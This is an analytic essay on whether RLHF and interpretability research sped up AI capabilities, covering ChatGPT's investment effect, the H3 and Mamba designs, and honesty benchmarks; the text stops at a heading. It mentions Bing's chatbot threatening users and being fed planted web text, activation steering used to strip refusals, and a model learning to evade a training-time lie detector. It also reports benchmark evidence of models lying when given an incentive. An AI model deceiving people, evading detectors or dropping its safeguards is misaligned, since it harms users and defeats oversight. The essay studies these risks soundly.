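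Reliability still matters a lot, because few people will use a program that works only when they phrase a request cleverly. InstructGPT had a large capability externality by Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition, which counts helpfulness and instruction-following as general capabilities. But people who see both as alignment goals would call the same result a success.

### The commercial route to faster progress

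A safety method can speed up AI development without making any model smarter. If it turns an impressive but hard-to-use model into a product, companies spend the resulting revenue and investment on larger models and more researchers. Rivals may then spend more too. Ouyang and colleagues came close to describing the first step when they concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

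OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and its analysts could not recall a consumer internet application growing faster. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in a debate with Christiano that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of its success to RLHF, which he regarded as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

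Habryka later explained how he reached a figure of that size. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between 200 and 500 billion dollars, that such totals varied by about half from year to year, and that the success of particular products explained half of that variation. That put the variation due to products at 50 to 125 billion dollars, so ChatGPT needed to explain only 8 to 20 per cent of it to be worth 10 billion. Another participant thought the totals were far too high. He calculated that a single technology company investing 50 billion dollars would have to find work for about 55,000 people and their equipment within a year.

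Christiano first called the estimate unreasonable, partly because he thought Habryka meant investment in a much smaller industry. Once he understood how broadly Habryka defined the industry, he said he would probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. If a year's progress were proportional to investment, that would bring AI forward by one to two and a half weeks. Returns usually diminish as spending grows, and Christiano guessed that an increase lasting one year would bring AI forward by less than a week.

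| Whose estimate | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Habryka, counting half of ChatGPT's effect | RLHF's part in ChatGPT | 4 to 8 weeks |

The last row is calculated from Habryka's statement that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano's smallest figure comes from his guess that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over the period. Three tenths of a per cent of four years is a little over four days. He called this a wild guess, and none of the other figures is based on a measurement either.

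The two men disagreed about what the money would fund as well as the amount. Habryka thought that investment prompted by ChatGPT would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending, so he multiplied its estimated effect by three to five. He also feared a race between Google and Microsoft, because he expected them to be less careful than the existing AGI laboratories and to make regulation harder. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors, and that sudden, visible progress could make the public more willing to support regulation.

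Christiano thought that ChatGPT had mainly closed a gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do. He expected that something else, probably the release of GPT-4, would have closed it soon anyway. In line with his argument about the overhang, he thought that closing it a week earlier did little harm and possibly some good. On this view, ChatGPT brought investment forward more than it increased the total, and Habryka's figure of 10 billion dollars would then greatly overstate the counterfactual effect.

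### Would supervised training have done nearly as well?

Habryka's claim that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT is too strong. OpenAI had trained a better underlying model, GPT-3.5, in between. ChatGPT was also free and had a simple chat window, whereas OpenAI had designed its earlier service for software developers. Christiano believed ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations.

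Two of OpenAI's models seemed to offer a test of this. The forum post *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on responses written by people and on model responses that people had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, released two days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and PPO.

Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the newer model with the older one. Given four worked examples, the older model correctly classified 91.6 per cent of 250 restaurant and shop reviews and the newer one 87.2 per cent, a difference of 11 reviews that could be due to chance. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30 per cent higher than the older one's. The newer model also gave the better explanation of its answers about three quarters of the time, and it could write a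 poem that rhymed. But it was wordy, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, against the older model's 23. Scale had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback, so it had an interest in a good result.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested the models on 21 datasets covering nine language-understanding tasks. The RLHF model and the supervised model performed about equally on most tasks, but the RLHF model was worse at judging sentiment and at recognising when sentences had the same meaning. In a test of identifying customers' opinions of particular laptop features, the RLHF model scored 83.8 per cent and the supervised model 86.4 per cent. Code-davinci-002, the model from which both were developed, had received neither kind of fine-tuning and scored 92.9 per cent. Small differences between these scores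 mean little, because Ye and colleagues used only 100 examples for code-davinci-002, up to 1,000 for the supervised model and the complete datasets for the RLHF model.

Like the InstructGPT tests, these results suggest that RLHF added little knowledge or understanding. They are weaker evidence about commercial value. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of customers' use of OpenAI's models, while classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent. RLHF seems to have helped most with writing, which Ye and colleagues did not test.

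The comparison also has flaws that a larger sample wouldn't fix. OpenAI noted that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so the two models may have differed in more than the training method. And because text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, the comparison can show what reinforcement learning added to a simpler use of human feedback, which is the question Christiano raised, but not how much human feedback contributed overall.

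In a cleaner experiment, Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a version of the same size that had received only the supervised training in step 1. Contractors preferred InstructGPT 73 per cent of the time, and contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. By the reward model's formula, this equals a lead of about one point. The supervised version hadn't learned from top-rated model responses as text-davinci-002 had, so a stronger supervised method might have narrowed the gap. "Nearly as well" still looks too generous for open-ended writing, even if it is fair for classification.

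#### The Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. The chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney, soon insulted and threatened some of its users. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed from its behaviour that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Habryka saw this as the missing experiment, in which a company used the next best method instead of RLHF and got a chatbot too erratic to sell. He thought that the main shortcoming of earlier chatbots was their embarrassing responses, and that preventing these was what RLHF did best.

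This argument is right about a weakness in the benchmark comparisons. A company may accept a chatbot that is slightly less accurate but not one that threatens people, and ordinary tests don't measure how a model behaves when thousands of users try to provoke it. But Bing is poor evidence about RLHF. Outsiders were guessing at how it had been trained. One commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, a Google chatbot, had not, even without RLHF. Bing's chatbot also read web pages, where users planted text to influence it. Microsoft later confirmed that it was running on GPT-4, so its underlying model was different from ChatGPT's.

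Habryka offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave Bing with far worse failures than ChatGPT. A controlled test would have trained one copy of a model with supervised learning alone and another with reinforcement learning, then let the public attack both. Without that test, the Bing episode shows that a strong model with poor fine-tuning can be a bad product, but not whether good fine-tuning requires reinforcement learning.

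### Would others have developed it?

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, safety researchers are responsible only for how much sooner it arrived because of their work. Others had the basic idea too. Christiano and colleagues cite work on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings going back to 2011, and describe their own contribution as making it practical for modern neural networks. Between 2016 and 2020, other groups used human feedback to train systems for translation, dialogue and story writing.

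Researchers in the wider field were teaching language models to follow instructions without RLHF. Two projects, FLAN and T0, trained models on large collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the same collections, contractors preferred InstructGPT 78 per cent of the time over the FLAN version and 79 per cent over the T0 version. Both versions were also slightly worse than the model trained only to imitate the contractors' responses. Ouyang and colleagues attributed these results to the public collections, which they said contain mostly tasks that are easy to score and too little of what customers want. The wider field therefore had a way to train on instructions but lacked the right examples, which a company with paying customers could have collected.

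Christiano's main evidence was John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman would have done this, or something equally good, whatever the alignment team did. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stayed away from RLHF if colleagues had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation. As evidence, Habryka wanted to see companies with no connection to OpenAI's safety researchers build RLHF independently. At the time, the only other laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which many of the same researchers had joined.

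That absence is some evidence for Habryka's view, because two and a half years had passed since GPT-3. The evidence is weaker than it looks because few companies then had a language model good enough to justify the effort. Christiano argued that competitors had not adopted RLHF because it was not yet important to their revenue, and that they would have done so once it was.

Another participant objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, they are to blame for its effects on capabilities. Christiano rejected both conclusions, writing that most research matters by making things happen earlier or in a better form, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The reply is sound, but if safety researchers gained two years to study RLHF's failures, companies may also have gained up to two years to sell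 its results. Christiano can claim a large benefit and a small harm only if the early years were worth more to safety research than to business. He supports this by saying that RLHF mattered little commercially at first.

He also thought his critics had chosen the wrong target. In his opinion, the best argument that safety-minded people had done harm was that they had helped train large language models in the first place.

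### From human feedback to reasoning models

RLHF may also have influenced later training methods. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the training that follows pretraining has changed. In 2022 and 2023, developers followed InstructGPT's sequence of supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning. By 2024, open recipes had added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is correct. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek centred the process on large-scale reinforcement learning for its R1 model, and by 2026 developers were training many specialist models.

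DeepSeek used the newer method to train R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, starting from a pretrained model and skipping supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote a group of answers to each mathematics or programming problem, and a program marked them. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model at this stage, partly because the language model might learn to exploit it. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent.

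R1-Zero's training therefore dropped the parts that distinguish RLHF, which are people's comparisons and the reward model fitted to them. Its reward came from a program, like the score in a video game, which is how reinforcement learning usually worked before Christiano and colleagues looked for an alternative. The learning algorithms did not come from RLHF either. The 2017 experiments used two existing ones. InstructGPT used PPO, which Schulman and others had designed for reinforcement learning in general, and DeepSeek used a variant of PPO.

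Reasoning models did inherit the practice of applying reinforcement learning to a large pretrained language model. InstructGPT showed that this could work on a model of GPT-3's size, and DeepSeek kept a penalty, similar to InstructGPT's, for moving too far from a reference model. OpenAI's alignment team also built some of the early tools and trained people to use them. These tools and experience probably saved later teams some time, though nobody has estimated how much.

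Any help that RLHF gave to reasoning models makes the case against it somewhat stronger, because that help contributed to a direct capability gain. InstructGPT mostly made existing abilities easier to use, whereas R1-Zero's training greatly increased the number of hard problems a model could solve. But researchers who had already used reinforcement learning to master games had an obvious reason to try it on mathematics, where answers are just as easy to check, so RLHF was probably a convenient starting point for them but not a necessary one.

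Reasoning models still need something like RLHF. R1-Zero solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the released version of R1, DeepSeek added supervised examples. In a final stage, it also used reward models trained on preferences to make the model more helpful and less harmful, because a program can't check those qualities the way it can check the answer to a math problem.

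## Has interpretability research helped others build stronger models?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Unlike RLHF, which is a training method, it doesn't change the model, so it can advance capabilities only when people use its findings to build something. In one well-documented case, Anthropic researchers described a mechanism called the induction head in 2022, and designers of a new kind of language model then used it to test their designs. Some of the largest open-weight models now include descendants of those designs, but it is much less clear how much of this the original finding caused.

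### Induction heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on information mainly from those with the largest weights.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a sequence the model has already seen. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers work together:

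1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. The word "sat" now carries the information that it came after "cat".
2. When the model reaches the second "cat", a head in a later layer searches for a token that came after "cat", and finds "sat". This is the induction head.
3. The induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

The same steps then produce "on the mat". They work for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the model is following a rule rather than recalling memorised common phrases. Ordinary one-layer transformers don't develop induction heads, because the second head needs the first head's output.

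Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads do more than copy. Language models predict later tokens in a text better than early ones because they have more context, an improvement called in-context learning. In-context learning also lets a user teach a model a task with a few examples in the prompt. The researchers measured it by comparing the model's error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th.

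Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training and disabled individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as a sudden jump in in-context learning. When the researchers changed the transformer's design to shift when induction heads could form, the jump shifted too. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and the researchers called their overall case circumstantial.

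Later researchers found induction heads in larger models too. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) scored the 1,024 heads of Meta's Llama-3-8B on how strongly they attend to the token that would continue a repeated sequence. About 30 heads (3 per cent) scored 0.3 or more, some as high as 0.98.

Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads because they hoped that understanding a model's internal structures would help researchers fix current safety problems and anticipate future ones. They were also interested in how suddenly induction heads appear, because a dangerous ability might appear just as abruptly. But in-context learning is a general capability, and they had published a simple account of what a model needs for it.

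### How H3 used the finding

Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. State-space models avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size, which they update at each token:

new memory = A × old memory + B × current token

The output is another combination, C × new memory + D × current token, and training determines the values of A, B, C and D. By 2022, such models did well on audio and other continuous signals but worse than transformers on language.

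In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason using two small tests that they took to be related to in-context learning, citing Olsson and colleagues. In the induction test, a model reads 30 tokens in which a special marker appears twice, and has to repeat the token that followed the marker the first time. In the associative recall test, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". They trained two-layer models of each type and recorded the percentage of correct answers.

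| Type of model | Induction test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state-space models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens at different points in the text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. It has a short memory that holds the last few tokens, a long memory that can hold a token for the rest of the text, and two multiplications that act as gates.

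If the text contains the pair "a 3", the short memory shows that the previous token was "a" when "3" arrives, so the first gate lets "3" into the long memory. When "a" appears again, the second gate lets "3" out. The layer does what an induction head does without comparing every token with every other.

The models that passed the tests also did better on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues compared models of about 125 million parameters by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. The two older state-space designs scored 24.9 and 24.0, H3 scored 21.0, and a transformer scored 20.6. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest scored 19.6, better than the transformer.

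### What the new designs save

Fu and colleagues proved that the compute an H3 layer needs grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of tokens in the input. For attention, it grows in proportion to n². For an input of 65,536 tokens, n² is about 4.3 billion, while n log n, with logarithms to base 2, is about 1 million, or 4,096 times smaller. Doubling the input quadruples the compute for attention but only slightly more than doubles it for the H3 layer.

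These formulas leave out constants, such as how many operations each step takes and how well a chip performs them. Measurements of Hyena, a successor to H3, show how much these constants matter. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, replaced H3's state-space layers with long filters that a small network generates, and allowed any number of gates. H3 is the special case of Hyena with two rounds of filtering and gating. The last column below gives Hyena's measured speed compared with a highly optimised version of attention.

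| Input length | n² | n log₂ n | n² divided by n log₂ n | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 67 million | 106,000 | 630 | 2 times |
| 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 1.05 million | 4,096 | 100 times |

The real gain is far smaller than the formulas suggest, but at the longer length it is still very large.

Poli and colleagues described their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", which tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. They added harder versions of the induction and recall tests, with more kinds of token and much longer texts, and used them to work out which properties of attention a less computationally demanding substitute has to keep. Two of these are that attention's operation depends on the text and that it can connect any two tokens, however far apart. A model with 335 million parameters that used their substitute, Hyena, and no attention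 matched a transformer on a large collection of text with 20 per cent less training computation.

### Did the advance last?

In 2023, safety researchers debated H3 as a real example of interpretability feeding into capabilities. One of them, Lawrence Chan, thought it should change few people's minds. As far as he knew, no advance that its inventors credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or persisted as models grew. He cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that structure people design by hand usually loses to simpler methods with more computing power. He also granted that, because so few advances last, one that did could matter a great deal.

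The evidence at the time supported him. The largest H3 model had 2.7 billion parameters, and the language models Poli and colleagues tested had fewer than a billion. But researchers continued this line of work.

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) again used an induction test to diagnose what earlier state-space models could not do. Its other main test, selective copying, adapts an older test that did not come from interpretability. The model must remember certain tokens and skip the filler between them. Earlier state-space models cannot choose what to keep because they apply the same fixed rule to every token. If a simplified model's memory is a single number, and the rule multiplies it by 0.9 at each step, a stored 5 fades to about 1.7 after ten filler tokens. Mamba lets the rule depend on the current token, so the model can multiply by 1 when it meets filler and keep the 5.

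Gu and Dao built Mamba's block by combining H3's design with a standard part of the transformer. Mamba passed the induction test on inputs of more than a million tokens, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the input. They reported that a version with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

By late 2025 the chip company NVIDIA was building its main open models this way. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models made mostly of Mamba-2 layers, a later version of Mamba, and mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each token, along with a few attention layers. It explains that this design is more efficient because attention uses a record that grows with every token generated, while a Mamba-2 layer's memory stays the same size. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters, with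 55 billion active for each token. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) presents two more Mamba-transformer hybrids.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses a more distant relative. Kimi (2026) introduced the model as the first open one with 2.8 trillion parameters, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the open frontier model. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, three in four of its attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. *Kimi Linear*, the technical report that introduced this method, presents it as an extension of Gated DeltaNet, which *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) had presented as an improvement on Mamba-2.

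The improvement is the delta rule, which corrects what the memory holds. Suppose a model has stored the value 3 under the key "a", and the text now pairs "a" with 7. A memory that only adds would hold 10. The delta rule looks up the old value, subtracts it from the new one to get 4, and adds some fraction of that difference. With a fraction of one half the memory holds 5, and with a fraction of 1 it holds 7. This is associative recall, the skill in Fu and colleagues' second test, for text in which a key's value changes.

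So Chan's claim no longer holds as he stated it. Designs whose inventors cited interpretability have contributed to very large models, including a leading open one, but they do not dominate the field. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4.1 uses compressed sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed for attention itself by having each token attend to only part of the earlier text. The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about their designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models contain anything similar.

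### How much credit interpretability deserves

The designs can be traced back to work by Olsson and colleagues, so that work had influence, but its counterfactual effect depends on what the designers would have done without it. Several facts suggest they would soon have reached similar designs.

Albert Gu and Tri Dao had been working on state-space memories since 2020, two years before the induction-heads paper, and Dao helped create H3 and Hyena. They already knew these models were weak on language. Fu and colleagues took the associative recall test from a 2016 paper on neural network memory, and the gating from linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. Much of H3's speed came from a new algorithm for running state-space layers on graphics chips. *Gated Delta Networks* traces the delta rule to work from 1960. It adds that an earlier model based on the rule drew little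 interest until researchers found an efficient way to train it on modern hardware.

The induction test did help by making the older state-space models' weakness hard to miss. They scored 78 and 86 on associative recall, which a designer might have dismissed as slightly worse than attention, but only 6.8 and 35.6 on the induction test, where attention scored 100. Olsson and colleagues had also given a reason to believe that such a simple puzzle mattered for real language.

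Fu and colleagues' own results suggest the benefit may be small in the kind of model companies now build. The team also tried adding two attention layers to Gated State Spaces, the design that had almost completely failed the induction test.

| Perplexity on ordinary text | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 is ahead by 3 points. With two attention layers in each model, its lead shrinks to 0.2 points, presumably because the attention layers can do the recall. Nemotron 3 and Kimi K3 are both hybrids, so their attention layers can also do some of it. The comparison used small models and passages of 1,024 tokens, though, and a better memory may matter more when a model with few attention layers has to process a whole book.

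Later engineers seem to remember H3 mainly as a hybrid of state-space and attention layers. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) credits it with showing that a limited amount of ordinary attention can make up for the weakness of state-space layers. Engineers didn't need interpretability to learn this, and Poli and colleagues cite Gated State Spaces alongside H3 as a design that needed attention layers to match a transformer.

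Interpretability therefore probably contributed a good diagnostic test that made one research programme somewhat faster, though nobody has estimated by how much. The effect is also limited because companies would have had other ways to handle long inputs if Mamba had arrived later, such as DeepSeek's solution to the same cost problem.

The change in design also makes safety research harder, because interpretability researchers have to develop new tools for models that their field helped to inspire. A researcher studying a transformer can look at which earlier tokens a head attends to, but a Mamba layer has no attention weights to inspect. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) instead tests for induction in Mamba by comparing its memory states at matching points in a repeated sequence. It finds that Mamba recognises the repetition but needs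 longer contexts than a transformer does.

### Using interpretability to improve a model directly

Fu and colleagues used an interpretability finding to choose a model's design before training it. A developer could also use interpretability on a particular model to find out what limits its performance or to guide its training. This would be a shorter route from safety research to capabilities, since nobody would need to invent a new architecture.

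Two recent projects show how closely diagnosing a model is tied to improving it. The 2026 study of Mamba looks for bottlenecks in the model's internal activity and uses them to steer its behaviour. Developers could use the same bottlenecks to find where the model might be losing information. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies induction heads together with neurons that make a model repeat itself. Users notice repetition, so controlling it would make a model more useful whether or not it made the model safer.

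A developer could also make an interpretability measurement part of the training reward. During RLHF, for example, the developer could lower an answer's reward when a detector finds that the model internally represents the answer as false. The model might become both more honest and more useful, which would make it hard to classify the gain as safety or capabilities. It might also learn to represent falsehoods in a form the detector misses. This would leave the developer worse off than before training, with a model that still misled people and a detector that no longer worked.

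### Safety methods that came from interpretability

The best-known safety method to come out of this research is activation steering. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers found that some directions in this space of numbers correspond to recognisable qualities of the output, such as its tone. To steer a model, they run it on two contrasting prompts, subtract one set of activations from the other, and add a multiple of the difference while the model answers a new question:

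steered activations = h + c × (h₁ − h₂)

Here h is the model's activations on the new question, h₁ and h₂ are its activations on the contrasting prompts, and c sets the strength. Suppose the activations are just three numbers, and a polite prompt gives (2, 1, 0) while a rude one gives (0, 1, 1). The difference is (2, 0, −1). If c is 0.5 and the new question gives (1, 3, 2), the steered activations are (2, 3, 1.5). The model continues from these numbers and, if the direction is right, answers more politely without being retrained.

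Researchers can also use steering to test their understanding. If they think a direction represents flattery, they can add it and see whether the model flatters more. A related method, inference-time intervention, derives the direction from many examples instead of a single pair. Its inventors used it to get more truthful answers. They had earlier studied a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which had formed an internal representation of the board. Other researchers found where a language model stores particular facts and then edited those facts.

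These methods are more directly connected to interpretability than Mamba is, because each acts on something researchers found inside a model. It is harder to establish how much safety they have added. Steering can weaken an unwanted behavior, but someone with an open-weight model can use the same arithmetic to weaken its refusals. Similarly, editing the facts a model has stored can insert errors as well as correct them.

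Critics of interpretability argued in 2023 that many more papers had used it for capabilities than for alignment. Its defenders replied that it had done little for either, because researchers still understood so little about what happens inside models. Counting papers would not settle the question if a few papers account for most of the effect. By 2026, interpretability had contributed a small part of the design of models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Some safety methods depended on it much more heavily, but there was less evidence of what those methods had achieved in real products.

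### Does targeted research leak less?

One critic in the 2023 debate compared the two cases. Olsson and colleagues had explored how transformers work in general, and their results helped people build better models. The early steering researchers had wanted to understand models' values in particular, and ended up with a way to control behaviour. The critic argued that capability improvements are easier to find than alignment improvements, so researchers who explore without a specific aim will mostly find capability improvements. The critic therefore advised studying only models' values and other matters that bear directly on alignment.

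Two cases are very little evidence, and they differ in more than their aims. Induction heads explain in-context learning, which every developer wants to improve. A targeted project on how models learn from examples in a prompt would have produced the same finding and been just as useful to Fu and colleagues. An exploratory project on how models represent cruelty might have produced nothing they could use. A project's subject seems to predict leakage better than how focused the project is.

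Targeted work also depends on earlier exploration. Inference-time intervention, for example, grew out of the Othello study, which investigated the basic question of whether networks build an internal picture of their surroundings. Another participant in the debate pointed out that focused research may solve a known problem with fewer resources, but only broad research is likely to reveal problems that nobody knew to look for. A model that hides its aims in an unexpected way would be such a problem.

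The premise that capability improvements are easier to find also weakens the conclusion. Christiano's argument about diminishing returns implies that one more capability improvement adds little, while a single good alignment method could help a lot if such methods are rare. Exploratory research could then do more good than harm even if it produced more capability ideas than safety ideas.

A narrower version of the advice still holds despite these objections. Findings about how a model acquires a general ability, such as recall over long texts, are more likely to help designers elsewhere than findings about how a particular model represents deception or flattery. A researcher can often tell before starting a project which kind of result it is likely to produce, so choosing projects with this in mind is a better safeguard than deciding later whether to publish.

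## How can one tell whether a project improves safety more than capabilities?

A researcher can measure what her method does to a model, though she can't easily predict how it will affect investment or other people's designs. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that she measure the change in her safety metric, such as accuracy under attack, and report it together with the change in a metric that tends to rise with general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet or an agent's score in Atari games. The two results show whether the method improved the balance between safety and capabilities, and whether it also met Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter standard of avoiding externalities.

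The second measurement has to cover gains as well as losses, which Chen and colleagues' check on their automated researchers did not. Even a check for gains covers only the abilities the researcher thought to test. For example, a method could leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged but make training cheaper, which would help anyone who builds models.

### The anomaly-detection plot

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate their advice with a plot of image classifiers. The horizontal axis is accuracy on ImageNet. The vertical axis is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same detection score used in the pretraining experiments. AUROC is the share of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image in which the unfamiliar image gets the higher anomaly score. Four familiar and five unfamiliar images make 20 pairs, so a detector that orders 17 of them correctly has an AUROC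 of 85 per cent.

Most of the points lie near a rising line, and a method makes differential progress only if it moves a classifier above that line.

At perfect accuracy, the line reaches only the 88 per cent that Hendrycks and Woodside calculated, so a classifier that never confused two familiar categories would still put 12 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. The two skills differ, since a program can sort cats from dogs perfectly and still call a toaster a cat with great confidence.

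The 88 per cent figure extrapolates a line that describes one generation of classifiers. In 2021, Fort and colleagues had already reached 96 per cent on a pair of CIFAR datasets with large pretrained models. That score isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that the wider field can raise the whole line by changing how it trains models. The plot is good evidence that accuracy alone would not have solved the problem for the kind of classifier it covers, but it doesn't show a limit on what capability research can do for detection.

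### Separating honesty from accuracy

Some safety metrics include a capability in their definition. A single truthfulness score, for example, doesn't show whether accuracy, calibration or honesty improved. In the fifth Pragmatic AI Safety post, Hendrycks and Woodside chose honesty rather than truthfulness as a research area specifically to avoid raising accuracy.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) makes this separation by questioning a model twice, first in a way meant to bring out what it believes and then in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. It measures accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the second statement with the belief. If a product failed a safety test, a model that believes it failed but tells a customer it passed is accurate but dishonest, while a model that wrongly believes it passed and says so is inaccurate but honest. The honesty score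 is 1 minus the proportion of lies, and evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model can score well by dodging questions.

On this benchmark, models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not consistently more honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a similar gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was accurate on 86 per cent of questions but honest on only 69 per cent. Its honesty was higher, at 74 per cent, with extended reasoning switched off. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) evaluated models for Dutch government work. GPT-5 scored highest for factuality and lowest for honesty, although across all the models the two scores had a slight positive correlation.

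Work on honesty can still improve capabilities as a side effect. Hendrycks and Woodside point out that developers could use a lie detector to uncover knowledge that a model has but doesn't show, and so improve the model's performance. They suggest studying how the model represents truth in general instead of extracting particular facts from it.

### How the Safetywashing study worked

Researchers had mostly relied on argument to decide which safety tests measure something separate from capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study proposed by co-author Hendrycks, used data to check which ones do. The title refers to presenting a gain in general capabilities as a gain in safety, which is easy to do when a safety test's scores rise whenever a model becomes more capable.

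The study had five steps:

1. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores in a matrix, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
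3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This is the capabilities component. It captured 70.8 per cent of the variation between the chat models, and 78.3 per cent in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had been through pretraining but not chat training.
4. They multiplied each model's rescaled scores by the component's weights and added the results to get its capabilities score.
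5. They gave the models each safety test, with scores arranged so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between those scores and the capabilities scores.

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The following example has five invented models, two capability tests and two safety tests.

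| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 40 | −1.5 | 30 | 60 |
| Q | 30 | 50 | −0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| R | 40 | 30 | −1.0 | 45 | 80 |
| S | 50 | 60 | 1.0 | 55 | 50 |
| T | 60 | 70 | 2.0 | 70 | 70 |

Scores on both capability tests have a standard deviation of about 14.1. Model S is 10 points above the mean on each, which is 0.71 standard deviations. Because there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the component gives each a weight of 0.71, so S's capabilities score is 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 1. The component captures 85 per cent of the variation in these scores.

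The Spearman correlation, when no models tie, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that Q and R change places. The sum of d² is therefore 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreak resistance the sum is 22 and the correlation is −0.1. By Ren and colleagues' standard, a company could use the truthfulness test for safetywashing much more easily than the jailbreak test.

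### What the study found in the models of 2024

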